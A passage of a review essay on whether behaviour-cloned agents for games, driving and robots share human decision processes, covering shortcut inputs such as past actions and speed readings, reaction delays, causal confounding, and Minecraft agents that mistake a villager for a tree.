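Both studies also asked evaluators which of two videos looked more human. An agent's win rate in these comparisons depends on its competition, and the first study included several agents whose obviously unnatural movements made them easy to beat. The best agent in that study won 71% of its comparisons, and the human recordings won 74%. In the second study, the same method won 48%, the improved version 54% and the human recordings 71%. The 71% in the first study therefore does not mean that the agent was almost indistinguishable from a person.

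Macro action quantization does affect the decision process in one way, by having the policy decide only once every nine actions. Guo, Chen and colleagues consider this a more natural way to slow an agent down than a delay set by hand. But nine gave the best overall results on similarity and success of the several lengths they tried, and is not an estimate of how often people make decisions. The method also puts no human limit on what the policy perceives, so an agent could move like a person while responding to details that no person would notice.

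### Limits without their human causes

An artificial delay can be just as superficial as a copied movement. Simmons and colleagues gave the processing delay a long tail and made the motor delay nearly symmetric. *The Self-Organization of a Spoken Word* describes two opposing older theories. One attributes the exponential part of a reaction time to perceiving and deciding and the bell-shaped part to moving, while the other reverses the two. The sum is the same either way, so both theories predict the same distribution of total reaction times, called the ex-Gaussian, and an agent built on the wrong theory could match people's timing perfectly. Some researchers doubt that the ex-Gaussian is a good description. In many experiments, the chance that a person who has not yet responded will do so in the next instant rises to a peak and then falls, which the ex-Gaussian does not reproduce.

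*Evidence accumulation in the integrated and primed Stroop tasks* argues more broadly that the parameters of an ex-Gaussian distribution, unlike those of the diffusion model, are not parameters of cognitive processes. In the diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence until there is enough for a decision, so weaker evidence leads to slower responses. The delays in the Lunar Lander agents are drawn in the same way whether the decision is easy or hard, so they can be right on average but wrong for a particular decision.

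Building a human limit into a language model can make it worse at predicting human behavior. Most language models have exact access to all the text they have been given so far, whereas people quickly forget the exact words. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, trained models with and without memory that fades. Fading memory helped the models learn language, but it made the probabilities they assigned to words less accurate predictors of how long people spend reading each word. Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static and Linear*, compared several kinds of memory limit and found that limits that depend on the content of the words in between best matched human reading times. So a designer has to know how human memory is limited as well as that it is, and cognitive scientists often disagree about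 how.

### What editable parts make possible

Separate modules make it easier to test a theory, though they do not settle these disagreements. A researcher who thinks that people overlook a button because of its color can change only the perception module, then compare the simulated user's behavior with that of people who see the original and altered colors. In a single cloned network, the researcher would first have to find out which weights affect the perception of color. Prompting a model to act frustrated is no better, because it may change what the model writes about its feelings without changing how long it persists.

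Editing one module leaves the underlying language model's knowledge intact. Chi and colleagues point out that the model may recognize an icon even when the simulated user's memory is empty. To simulate someone who has never used a computer, a researcher would have to remove or block that knowledge, or test the simulator on an interface with unfamiliar icons.

The written records that modules pass to one another can also be misleading. In one run, the record described a click on a smiling-face icon, but the click landed on the browser icon beside it. Chi and colleagues therefore counted the clicks that actually happened. The modules' names can mislead too. Chi and colleagues say that the division into five modules is a design choice that the underlying psychological theories do not require. A number called "frustration" works like frustration only if changing it changes the simulated user's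 behavior in the way that becoming more or less frustrated changes a person's.

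## Whether agents use information that people do not

Designers who build human limits into an agent expect that it would otherwise use information that people lack or ignore. Experimenters can check this by adding, removing or falsifying a piece of information in the agent's input and seeing how its behavior changes. Some kinds of information ruin the agent's performance once it acts on its own, while others only make it quicker or more precise than a person.

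### The agent's own past actions

The term "causal confusion" comes from experiments by de Haan and colleagues. They took tasks that cloned policies could learn and added the demonstrator's previous action to the observation. In Pong and two other Atari games, they printed the action on the screen as a small white number. In MountainCar and Hopper, where the policy controls a simulated one-legged robot, they added it to the list of measurements. Policies in the comparison group saw the ordinary game screen, or a random number in place of the action. Both groups used the same networks and demonstrations.

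All the policies predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. The comparison group's scores approached the demonstrator's as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to score as well, or never did. In Pong, they had a lower prediction loss than the comparison group but played worse.

Copying the previous action predicts a demonstration well. But when the policy plays, the number on the screen is the policy's own last action, so a policy that copies it gets stuck repeating that action, like the light policy in the obstacle example.

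The demonstrators in these tasks were programs, not people. De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues on driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Two policies with the same architecture received an overhead view of the road, and one also received the car's recent positions. The policy with this history predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. When it controlled the car, however, it drove a distance of 144.92, compared with 268.95 for the policy without history. It also had about twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38), although these figures varied a lot.

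Human drivers also know where they have just been, so the history gave the policy no information that people lack. The problem was presumably that the policy relied on the history instead of on what it observed of the road.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to find out which features the policy should ignore. During training, a random mask *G* hides some of the features *X*, and the network receives the mask along with whatever is left:

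$$\pi_G(X) = f(X \odot G,\; G)$$

Here ⊙ means that each feature is multiplied by 1 or 0. With *n* features there are 2<sup>n</sup> possible masks, and a single network learns a policy for each of them. The researchers then either let policies with different masks act and compare their scores, or ask the demonstrator what to do in the situations where the masked policies disagree most. They use the scores or answers to choose which mask to keep. Both options need data beyond the recordings. De Haan and colleagues report that their method needed far fewer answers from the demonstrator than DAgger did.

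### Why developers still disagree about history

Developers have known about this problem for years, and many leave past actions out. *Conditional Optimal Transport and Triangular Maps for Imitation Learning* (2026) gives its policies only observations, because adding recent actions made them perform worse in preliminary experiments.

Yue and colleagues made the opposite choice and gave their game-playing agent its past actions. They found that it behaved more like a person with this input, because it learned to hold a key down for many frames before switching, though they show this in videos and do not measure it. Suppose players hold the forward key in 90% of frames, in long stretches. A policy that cannot tell whether the key is already down, and presses it with probability 0.9 in each frame, would let go about twice a second at 20 frames per second, far more often than the players do.

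The same input also made the agent prone to copying its previous keys. Yue and colleagues saw a lot of copying when they had little data, and when the main network predicted the keys directly instead of passing its output to a small separate network that chose them. Adding the separate network and more data greatly reduced the copying. The input made the agent's behavior look more human, but it also encouraged a process that no human uses. Players know which key they are holding, but they don't keep holding it merely because they held it a moment ago.

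In *Cortex*, Malyshau (2026) found past actions less useful when training a small agent on the *Quake* recordings from Yue and colleagues' data set. An input showing which keys the agent had just held made prediction easy, but the agent tended to get stuck on one action. Hiding the input half the time during training reduced this problem, but the agent still played no better than one without the input. It died in 16 of 20 games, compared with 15 for the other agent, and killed at least one enemy in 17, compared with 19. These differences are too small to show that the input made it play worse.

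Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, trained simulated robots on a task that requires memory, entering the password 1112134 on a set of buttons. The buttons look the same after each press, so the robot has to keep track of how many it has pressed. The policies received past images. To find out what the policies had learned from these images, the researchers trained a separate classifier to predict the number of presses from each policy's internal features.

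The classifier did well on human-style demonstrations for every policy. Its error on the policies' own attempts was 7.2 times as large for a policy trained to predict the next 10 actions, and 2.9 times as large for one trained to predict the next 50. A policy can probably predict the next few actions by continuing what the demonstrator was doing, but predicting 50 requires more information about the task.

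Mark and colleagues then tried rewarding a policy during training for representing the correct number of presses, which a person entering the password would keep in mind. This made the count more accurate on new demonstrations. But on the policy's own attempts, the accuracy of the count fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate from 56% to 19%. The policy had apparently learned to infer the count from details of how demonstrations unfold, and these details differed in its own, clumsier attempts.

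The researchers blame a lack of coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and demonstrators who rarely make mistakes produce only a small fraction of them. The researchers therefore use a vision-language model to pick out a few key images, such as those in which a button goes down, and give the policy these instead of the whole history. On real robots, this raised success rates by 70% over the best alternative. Although the aim was reliability, the resulting memory is also rather more like a person's, since people tend to remember pressing a button but not every hand movement leading up to it.

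Copying may not explain all the harm from giving an agent its history. *MOON* (2026) examines agents that follow written directions through a building. After such an agent strays from the route, its stored images make it less likely to recover. But most of this harm remained when the researchers replaced the images with copies of the current one or with noise of the same length, so the content of the earlier images cannot have been the main cause. *MOON*'s remedy is to clear the agent's history when an alarm indicates that it has gone off course, without changing the policy.

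### Controllers drawn on the screen

Magne and colleagues faced a more direct leak, because the videos they used to train their gaming agent, NitroGen, show the player's actions on screen. The player's software draws a controller in a corner of the picture and lights up each button as the player presses it. To get action labels without recording key presses, the team used a program that finds the controller by comparing the picture with about 300 templates, and a neural network that then identifies the buttons pressed and the joystick positions. The network gets the buttons right in 96% of frames.

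But if a program can read the buttons from the picture, so can the policy. It could then predict the player's actions from the controller drawn in the corner of the screen and learn nothing about the game. This would be an even stronger shortcut than de Haan and colleagues' white number, because the drawing shows roughly the current action, not the previous one. Testing on held-out videos would not reveal the problem, since they contain the drawing too. In live play there is no controller on the screen, so the policy would have no basis for choosing its actions.

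Magne and colleagues therefore mask the controller in all their videos before training, but games also display the effects of a player's actions. *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games* (Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki, 2020) describes a gun in *Doom* that gives off a long-lasting blue flash. The flash is visible in many of the frames where the player is holding the fire button, so a policy learns to fire when it sees the flash. Masking every effect of this kind would hide much of the game.

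### The speed of the car

Self-driving systems usually receive readings of the car's own motion as well as camera images. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) asked how much the systems' success depends on these readings. They used nuScenes, a set of recorded drives that had become a standard test. Each system plans the car's path for the next three seconds, and its score is the average distance between that path and the human driver's.

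Li and colleagues built Ego-MLP, a small network that receives no images, only the car's speed, acceleration and heading, and a command such as "turn left". They compared it with two well-known camera-based systems, UniAD and VAD. They also measured how often the planned paths crossed the edge of the road.

| System | Average distance from the human's path | Paths crossing the road edge |
|---|---|---|
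| Ego-MLP (motion readings only) | 0.35 m | 2.93% |
| VAD, cameras and readings | 0.37 m | 2.47% |
| UniAD, cameras and readings | 0.46 m | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 3.82% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 1.93% |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 8.62% |

A system that could not see the road came closer to the human's path than either of the systems that could. This was easy to do because 73.9% of the recordings show a car driving straight ahead. The system that could not see the road also left it more often, but the standard score did not penalize that.

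Ego-MLP does well without cameras, but VAD might still use its own, so Li and colleagues tested VAD separately by altering its inputs. When they replaced all the camera images with blank ones, VAD could no longer detect anything around it, but its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 m. When they kept the images and halved the speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 m. With a false reading of 100 m/s (360 km/h), VAD planned paths that were more than 200 m off on average. A human driver whose speedometer showed that speed would notice from the view that it was wrong.

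Speed may not count as a shortcut, since where a car will be in a second depends mostly on its current speed, and people take their speed into account too. But the readings also reflect what the human driver has already decided. A car traveling at 10 meters per second covers 30 meters in three seconds, or 16.5 meters if it is slowing by 3 meters per second every second. A planner that receives the deceleration can infer that the driver is braking without detecting the red light ahead. In the recordings, a human driver has always seen the light already, but no one has done so for the planner when it is driving. *MOON* cites an earlier experiment in which a driving policy that received its own speed learned that a stopped car tends to stay stopped.

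The first version of NAVSIM, a later driving benchmark, leaves out scenes that a car could handle by keeping a constant speed. It runs the planned path through a four-second simulation and scores it for safety, progress and comfort, no longer for resemblance to the human's path. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) lists a score of 66.4 out of 100 for a network that receives only motion readings; human drivers score 94.8.

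This may not be a solution, because Löwens and colleagues found another way to do well without seeing the traffic. They took a leading planner, DrivoR, and replaced its current camera input with stored information from up to ten earlier drives within 20 m of the same spot. This information could show the road layout and where traffic is usually heavy, but not which cars were there now. The modified planner scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 for the original with working cameras.

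Part of the explanation is that the modified planner drove more cautiously, and another part is the leak from the motion readings. Löwens and colleagues examined cases in which it stopped at a red light or a crosswalk, and in most of them the car was already braking when the test began. Their experiment shows that a planner can get a high score on this test without reacting to the traffic. It does not show that DrivoR itself drives from memory, and in tests on unfamiliar locations they found no sign that ordinary camera-based planners depend on memorized places.

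The modified planner did much worse on Bench2Drive, a simulated test with longer routes in which the planner gets new input after every step. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies Bench2Drive as fully closed-loop, and the first version of NAVSIM as logged evaluation with simulation-based scores. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), Bench2Drive is now the default closed-loop test for such systems. Closed-loop tests can also have shortcuts. Planners need some indication of where to go, and *Comfortably Stuck* cites evidence that those given target points along the route learn to steer toward the next point instead of working out the lane from the images. Such a planner does well as long as the points are in the right lane.

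### Details that only a machine would notice

An agent can also respond to image features that no person could see. Yue and colleagues' agent played differently when its training and live programs shrank the images in slightly different ways, which would not have changed how a person played.

The same agent gets far less detail than a player does. A 192 by 192 image has 36,864 pixels, less than 2% of the roughly 2.1 million on a common 1920 by 1080 monitor. Kanervisto and colleagues point out that shrinking the picture blurs text and can make small objects disappear. The agent may therefore miss a distant enemy that any player would notice. It may also react to rounding errors that no player could, but it would be misleading to say that it sees better than a person.

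Agents may also have a different amount of time to respond than people do. Magne and colleagues' simulator stops the game's clock while the network computes, so the agent responds instantly in game time. Malyshau used the same arrangement. Stopping the clock did not save much computing time in Malyshau's tests, where the agents needed between 4 and 51 milliseconds per call, less than the stretch of play that each call covered. But a person needs far longer than that to see something and press a key, and the game keeps running in the meantime.

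### Human reaction delay in the recordings

This difference in timing also affects training. When a player fires at an enemy, the recording pairs the key press with the image on the screen at that instant, but the player was responding to an earlier image.

Suppose each enemy in a game is visible for half a second, and a player always starts firing 250 milliseconds after an enemy appears and stops 250 milliseconds after it disappears. At 20 frames per second, the enemy is on the screen for ten frames, and the player fires only in the last five. A policy that receives one frame at a time cannot tell these ten frames apart, so its best prediction is to fire with probability 0.5 whenever there is an enemy. When it plays, its first shot comes after an average delay of one frame, or 50 milliseconds. It has learned from the player as well as its input allows, but it reacts five times as fast. It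 also fires intermittently, and sometimes fires when no enemy is visible, because the player kept firing for five frames after each enemy vanished.

Kanervisto and colleagues tried to correct this mismatch in 2020. They moved the recorded actions a few frames earlier, so that each action went with an image closer to the one that had prompted it:

$$\text{train on } (s_i,\; a_{i+d}) \quad \text{instead of} \quad (s_i,\; a_i)$$

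Here *s*<sub>i</sub> is the image in frame *i*, *a*<sub>i</sub> is the action recorded with it, and *d* is the size of the shift. In one collection of Atari recordings, scores rose significantly in three of the five games, with the largest gains at a shift of five frames, or 83 milliseconds. In *Ms. Pac-Man* a small shift made little difference. In *Video Pinball* the agent scored highest without a shift, but still lower than an agent that pressed buttons at random.

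In a second Atari collection, recorded in an experiment where the game waited for the player to act before moving on, a shift of two frames (33 milliseconds) brought smaller but consistent gains. In *Doom*, a shift of 114 milliseconds helped slightly. Kanervisto and colleagues recommend a shift of about 100 milliseconds for human recordings in general.

No single shift can be right for every action, because players react late to surprises but also anticipate events, and may decide to jump before a gap comes into view. Magne and colleagues' labels have a further error because the software that draws the controller adds a small delay.

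The correction makes the agent more like a person in what it responds to, but less like one in its timing. In the example above, a shift of five frames pairs every frame containing an enemy with firing, and every other frame with not firing. The policy then responds to the enemy, as the player did, but with no delay. To reproduce both the cause and the timing, an agent needs either a memory of when the enemy appeared or an artificial delay like the one in Simmons and colleagues' Lunar Lander agents. Developers who only want a high score have no reason to add either.

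### When the person knew more than the agent

In the cases so far, the agent had information that the person lacked or did not use. The person can also have information that the agent lacks. Suppose the operator of a robot arm has been told on some days that a cup is in the left drawer and on others that it is in the right one, but the camera shows only two closed drawers. Nothing in the image explains the operator's choice, so the best prediction for the first movement is 50% left and 50% right.

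After that, the recordings are easy to predict. If the arm has begun to move left, the operator knows the cup is on the left and will keep going. A policy with access to the history will learn this pattern. When it acts on its own, it picks a side at random and then treats its own movement as evidence of where the cup is. It reaches for the drawer as confidently as the operator did but is wrong half the time. Yet its predictions on recordings would be nearly perfect after the first step, and it would open each drawer as often as the operator.

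Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, refer to such errors as causal delusion. They separate hidden influences that the expert knew about from random disturbances that nobody knew about. In their example, an airline's pricing experts know about holidays and events that do not appear in the data. Fluctuating operating costs also change the final price, but the experts don't know about these when they decide on a profit margin. An imitator should reproduce the response to the holidays and leave out the effect of the costs. In symbols,

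$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

where *a*<sub>t</sub> is the recorded action, π<sub>E</sub> is the expert's policy, *s*<sub>t</sub> is what the imitator can observe, *u*<sub>t</sub> is what only the expert knows, and ε<sub>t</sub> is the disturbance. Since the imitator never learns *u*<sub>t</sub>, the best it can do is estimate the expert's average decision from the history *h*<sub>t</sub> of earlier observations and actions. Call this estimate π(*h*<sub>t</sub>). Plain cloning gets it wrong, because the recent history also contains traces of the disturbance, and the policy learns to reproduce those too.

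Shao and colleagues' solution is to assume that disturbances more than *k* steps apart are unrelated. They then look for a policy whose errors average out to zero given any history that ended *k* steps ago:

$$E[\,a_t - \pi(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}\,] = 0$$

Old history cannot predict the current disturbance, so a policy that satisfies this condition must explain the expert's decisions without relying on the disturbance. The method also assumes that the disturbance is added to the action. Without such assumptions, recordings generally cannot determine the expert's policy, however many there are.

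History is therefore useful here, although it was harmful in Pong. It can help the imitator infer what the expert knew when the environment's response reveals that information, as when a week of strong ticket sales suggests a holiday. If only the expert's own actions revealed the information, as with the drawers, history cannot help because those actions are missing once the imitator is in control.

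Lack of information can also drive an agent toward a bad substitute. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, set up a maze in which an expert steers a simulated ant-like robot. The expert knows which way the robot is facing. The imitator does not, but it has a compass. A wind that neither the compass nor any other sensor reports separately pushes the robot around and also disturbs the compass. The relevant influences are

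$$\text{outcome} \leftarrow \text{wind} \rightarrow \text{compass} \leftarrow \text{orientation} \rightarrow \text{action}$$

The compass has no effect on what the expert does or on whether the robot reaches the goal. It predicts the expert's turns only because of the wind and the robot's orientation. A policy may learn, for instance, to turn right when the compass points east. This works as long as the wind blows as it did in the recordings, but in a different wind the robot turns into walls.

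Researchers who know the diagram of influences can calculate which observations are safe to use. Here, the calculation keeps the robot's position, joint angles and speeds from the last few steps, and discards the compass. Tagor and colleagues compared ordinary methods with versions restricted to the safe observations in changed conditions. They did the same with a simulated humanoid robot whose vibration sensor was disturbed by earth tremors. The table shows the share of attempts that reached the goal.

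| Maze | Expert | Ordinary cloning | Cloning from safe observations | Best method using safe observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6% | 0.0% | 77.9% | 90.7% |
| Ant, large | 55.9% | 0.0% | 39.8% | 58.9% |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 24.7% |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

The difference is very large in the ant mazes but within the margin of error in the large humanoid maze, where even the expert rarely succeeded. The methods in the last column also involved practice in the maze, so they are not pure cloning. The restricted versions received a few steps of history that the ordinary ones did not, which may account for some of their advantage.

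During training, three of the ordinary methods did about as well as their restricted counterparts, and sometimes better. The ordinary methods' weakness appeared only when the wind or the tremors changed, so tests in the original conditions would not have exposed it.

The experts in this study were trained programs, and the researchers designed the diagram of influences themselves. Nobody has such a diagram for a human driver or player. A designer who does not know that the wind affects both the compass and the robot has no principled reason to exclude the compass, and might well consider it the most useful sensor available.

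### Fragile, or only unlike a person

Shortcuts make an agent fragile because they fail when their link to the person's reason for acting breaks. For past actions, the link breaks as soon as the agent takes control. For a controller drawn on the screen, it breaks when the agent moves from videos to the game, and for the compass, it breaks when the wind changes. If the link holds, the agent may perform well for a long time, as the memory-based planner did on NAVSIM.

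A surplus, such as more accurate or faster information about the person's actual reason, does not have this weakness. An agent that measures the distance to an obstacle to the nearest centimeter, or responds to it in 10 milliseconds, is unlike a human driver but will still brake for obstacles in an unfamiliar city. The difference can matter for other purposes. A game studio that tests a level with fast agents may underestimate how hard the level is for people. A car that brakes instantly might also surprise the driver behind, who expects a human delay.

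Some inputs are reliable for one purpose but not for another. A car's speed, for example, is a reliable guide to where the car will be in half a second, but not to whether there is a red light ahead. To tell whether an agent is fragile, we therefore need to know what it uses each input for, and whether the input would still serve that purpose if the agent, rather than a person, had chosen the previous action. A list of the inputs that people lack does not provide this information.

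## Whether agents that match in familiar situations match in new ones

A cue that is reliable in every recorded situation can still mislead an agent in a new one. The best-documented example involves VPT, the Minecraft agent that OpenAI trained on labeled internet videos. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied a version that OpenAI had trained further by reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe. They examined its network and tested it in scenes that players are unlikely to have filmed.

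### Playing with six seconds of memory

This agent starts nearly every game by going to the nearest tree, chopping four logs and beginning to make tools. It makes an iron pickaxe in about 80% of episodes and finds diamonds in 20%, but rarely makes a diamond pickaxe. A successful run takes 3 to 10 minutes, but the network's input covers only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds.

To learn how the agent keeps track of such a long task, Jucys and colleagues examined its 64 attention heads. Each head is a part of the network that gives every remembered frame a weight and passes on information mainly from the frames with the highest weights. Together, the heads always attend to the last three or four frames and to a few earlier key frames, such as those showing a dirt block breaking, a cobblestone block breaking, or the notice that appears when the agent has made a stone pickaxe. Jucys and colleagues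 suggest that the agent uses these frames to identify which stage of the task it has reached, but they call this speculative.

Some heads have narrower roles. One attends to the previous frame whenever the inventory is open, and another switches to the current frame when the agent looks up. A third attends mostly to every fourth frame, even when the researchers show it the same image 1,000 times. This rhythm therefore comes from the network, not the game.

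When the researchers erased the agent's memory at every step, it barely managed to reach a tree and chop one log, and it never crafted anything. A single image often shows what to do next. For example, a player with a stone pickaxe but no iron one should look for iron. But the agent also copes when its tools are in unusual slots, or in parts of the inventory that are visible only when the menu is open. Jucys and colleagues infer that it uses past frames to work out where it is in the task, and that it has probably learned to play "in a different way than humans".

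This is a reasonable guess, but the paper does not compare the agent's memory or attention with a player's. It reports that a proficient player needs 20 minutes on average to make the pickaxe. The agent's faster times are little evidence of how it plays, because its games last only ten minutes and it could not have succeeded more slowly than that. The paper's other human comparison weighs against the guess. The musician Clive Wearing had severe amnesia and could remember only about the last seven seconds, yet he could still play long piano pieces, so a short memory alone does not make a skilled performance unlike a human one.

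### The villager under the leaves

Image-recognition networks often identify objects by incidental features, such as the background, so Jucys and colleagues looked for Minecraft villagers standing under tree leaves. They found that the agent sometimes attacked these villagers. The villagers quickly ran away, and the agent stopped attacking.

The researchers then replaced the trunk of an oak with a villager in brown clothes, left leaves and logs overhead, and put four invisible blocks around the villager so it could not run. The agent approached this "villager-tree" in most episodes. In roughly 30% of them it punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches.

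Several observations suggest that the agent treated the villager as a tree trunk. In one episode, it opened its inventory after the attack, as it normally does after chopping a tree, although it had collected nothing. Maps of the pixels that most affected its output indicate that it relies more on the leaves than on the trunk when a tree is far away. One of its image-processing layers showed no clear boundary between the villager and the tree. Changing only the color of the villager's clothes, or removing only the leaves, could show which feature matters most.

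The agent may not have confused the two completely. It usually gives attacking a probability above 99.99% when it faces a real tree. In a preliminary test, the researchers blocked every attack to which it gave a probability below 99%. It then left the villager alone and still chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, which suggests that it was less certain about the villager. (It later got stuck trying to dig through grass, so the rule was not a usable fix.)

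The scene is contrived, as Jucys and colleagues say. Villagers rarely stand still under leaves, and never behind invisible barriers. The agent also had more than 230,000 in-game hours of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for obtaining a pickaxe, and the first step toward one is chopping logs. According to *GROOT* (2023), a study that compares several Minecraft agents, this version of VPT has lost most skills that do not lead to diamonds, and it looks for trees wherever it starts. Reinforcement learning may therefore have made the agent more likely to attack anything resembling a trunk than it would have been after training on the videos alone.

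Finally, Jucys and colleagues did not test human players in this scene, so there is no human result to compare with the 30% figure. Most readers will assume that a player would recognize the villager, and they are probably right.

### The same agent trained 140 times

Jucys and colleagues compared their work to a behavioral biology lab with a single rat. They predicted that retraining VPT several times, changing only the random numbers used in training, might produce agents that treat the villager differently from one another.

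In 2026, *MultiSTEVE-1s* reported a test of this with 140 fine-tuned versions of VPT. The training procedure came from *STEVE-1* (2023), which taught VPT to follow instructions such as "chop trees". All the training settings were identical, and only the randomness varied, such as in the starting weights and the data. The agents were similarly capable on familiar tasks. But in one version of the villager scene, one agent killed villagers less than 5% of the time and another nearly 50%.

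These two agents are presumably extremes, so agents must typically differ by less. Chance would also produce some spread. If all 140 agents had a true rate of 25% and each met the villager 100 times, the lowest and highest observed rates would be around 14% and 37%. With that many trials, a range from 5% to 50% would be too wide to be due to chance alone.

A large difference in killing could still come from a modest difference in the policy, because a kill takes many punches. Suppose an agent always attacks the villager at first, and throws each of the 20 punches with probability *p*, stopping for good when it fails to throw one. It then kills the villager with probability *p*<sup>20</sup>:

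$$0.861^{20} \approx 0.05, \qquad 0.966^{20} \approx 0.50$$

The killing rates show that the two agents' decision processes differ, but not whether the agents differ in how they perceive the villager or only in how readily they give up.

The evidence from inside the network is also mixed. Several of VPT's attention heads kept their roles after the new training, but how strongly they attended to the same meaningful frame varied substantially between agents. A head's role also does not show how much the agent depends on it. An earlier study, *Mining the Diamond Miner*, found a head in VPT that encodes attacking, but disabling it made little difference to the agent's performance.

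### How one bit can change an agent

For some of the 140 training runs, the researchers flipped only the least significant bit of one starting weight, the smallest change the computer can store. The resulting agents acted nearly as differently from one another as agents trained with new random starting weights and data order.

Training can amplify such a small change because every update depends on the current weights. A slightly different weight leads to a slightly different update, which makes the next update differ a little more. If the difference grew by 1% at each step, it would be ten million times larger after about 1,600 steps. Real growth is less regular, but training runs are often much longer than that.

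Researchers had already found this effect in other networks. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) changed one starting weight by one bit in image classifiers and language models, and final performance varied about as much as with any other source of randomness. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) multiplied one weight by 1.001 early in training. After 128 passes through the data, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test cases, compared with 5.19% for networks trained from different random seeds. The change had much less effect in short training runs. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that changing one weight early in training reliably made two networks diverge, but changing it later did not.

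If two agents learn from the same recordings and differ only by one flipped bit, facts about the Minecraft players cannot explain why the agents act differently, because the bit carries no information about the game or its players.

Nor would the recordings do much to correct the difference. The 70,000 hours of video used to train VPT contain about 5 billion frames. Suppose a villager stands still under leaves in 500 of them, and the player never attacks. An agent that gives attacking a probability of 0.5 in those frames has a higher loss there than one that gives it 0.01. Averaged over all the frames, the gap is

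$$\frac{500}{5 \times 10^9}\,\log\frac{0.99}{0.5} \approx 7 \times 10^{-8}$$

No ordinary evaluation would detect a gap that small, and training would have almost no reason to remove it.

The same thing happens in simpler settings. *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization* describes more than 1,000 reinforcement learning agents that learned to reach a colored object. Retraining with a different random seed could change which object an agent preferred when color and shape were no longer paired, and a few agents behaved very differently from the rest. Park and Levine found a related effect in imitation agents, where rescaling the inputs changed success rates but left prediction errors almost the same.

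### What follows about a shared process

The MultiSTEVE-1s agents perform the same on familiar tasks but act differently in new scenes. If they shared a decision process, they should act alike in new scenes too, so at least two decision processes can produce the same familiar performance. Performance on familiar tasks therefore cannot show that either agent uses the human process.

This argument allows that one of the agents might treat villagers much as a player does. It also leaves open how much their processes differ, since both could run the same computation with slightly different thresholds. But no one could have predicted from their scores on familiar tasks alone which agent would kill ten times as often.

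More training data might narrow the range of situations in which agents fail to match people. In *STEVE-1*, an agent trained on less data often punched the air when asked to look up and punch a tree, while one trained on more data walked to a tree first. The researchers describe such errors as decreasing with scale. Even so, Jucys and colleagues easily got a STEVE-1 agent to demolish a house when they asked it to chop trees.

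### People also make mistakes

One can reply that people also misperceive things and differ from one another. A player looking for wood who glimpses something brown under leaves may punch it. Jucys and colleagues mention a similar mistake by the male Australian jewel beetle, which mistakes brown beer bottles for females. Players also differ in how quickly they give up. If one person attacked the villager in 5% of encounters and another in 50%, we would not conclude that only one of them had a human decision process.

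The reply holds as long as the human rates are unknown. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) raises the same problem about another kind of model. Chess experts rely on recognizing familiar groups of pieces, so they too might choose worse moves when the pieces are placed at random. The researchers had no human results on those positions and could not rule this out, so they put more weight on illegal moves. The rules are the same in every position, so a person who knows them should get slower on an unfamiliar board but not break them more often. GPT-5, with a moderate amount of reasoning, proposed illegal moves in more than 10% of the unfamiliar positions, even though it generated about five times as much reasoning text there as in familiar ones.

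The number of punches might serve a similar purpose in Minecraft. A person could understandably mistake a villager for a trunk at a glance. But a villager flashes red when hit and a trunk does not, so a player who made this mistake should notice it well before the twentieth punch. This is only an expectation about people, and an experiment could check it.

Such an experiment would give players the same goal as the agent, the same picture at the same resolution, and no sound. The players would come across the villager among ordinary trees, without warning. The researchers would record the first punch and the kill separately, then ask each player what they thought they were hitting, since some players attack villagers for fun.

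Testing each person once would give an average attack rate but would not show how much people vary. If 30% of players attacked, everyone might attack 30% of the time, or three players in ten might always attack and the rest never do. Repeating the same scene would not distinguish these cases, because people would remember the villager, whereas the agent's weights stay fixed. Players and agents would instead need to face the same series of different disguises. If people's rates then varied as widely as the agents' around a similar average, the villager scene would no longer be evidence of a difference between them. If people often threw one punch but almost never a fifth, the agent might perceive the scene much as people do but would differ from them in how long it kept attacking.

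### People and agents in the same new situations

Researchers still often measure resemblance only on recordings. In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained agents to play *Super Mario Bros.* and tested whether they could win on 1,000 new levels. But they measured human-likeness on recorded human play, by counting how often the agent's most likely action was the one the person took. Agents trained only for reward matched the person's action 1.5% of the time, and agents trained only to imitate matched it 39.7% of the time. The researchers state that they make no claim about strategy or intent, and they note that the measure gives no credit for a different action that a person might equally well have taken.

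Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested people and agents on the same altered games. They edited the memory of Atari games while the games were running, mostly to make them easier. In one version of *Freeway*, the cars that a chicken has to dodge stand still. About 130 people each practiced one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15 minutes.

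People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, falling slightly in *Bank Heist* and more clearly in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the maze had changed. Most of the agents' scores fell sharply. Even the most robust standard agent lost more than half its score in 10 of the games. Earlier work had found that agents playing *Pong* tracked the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball, and did worse when the opponent stopped moving or disappeared.

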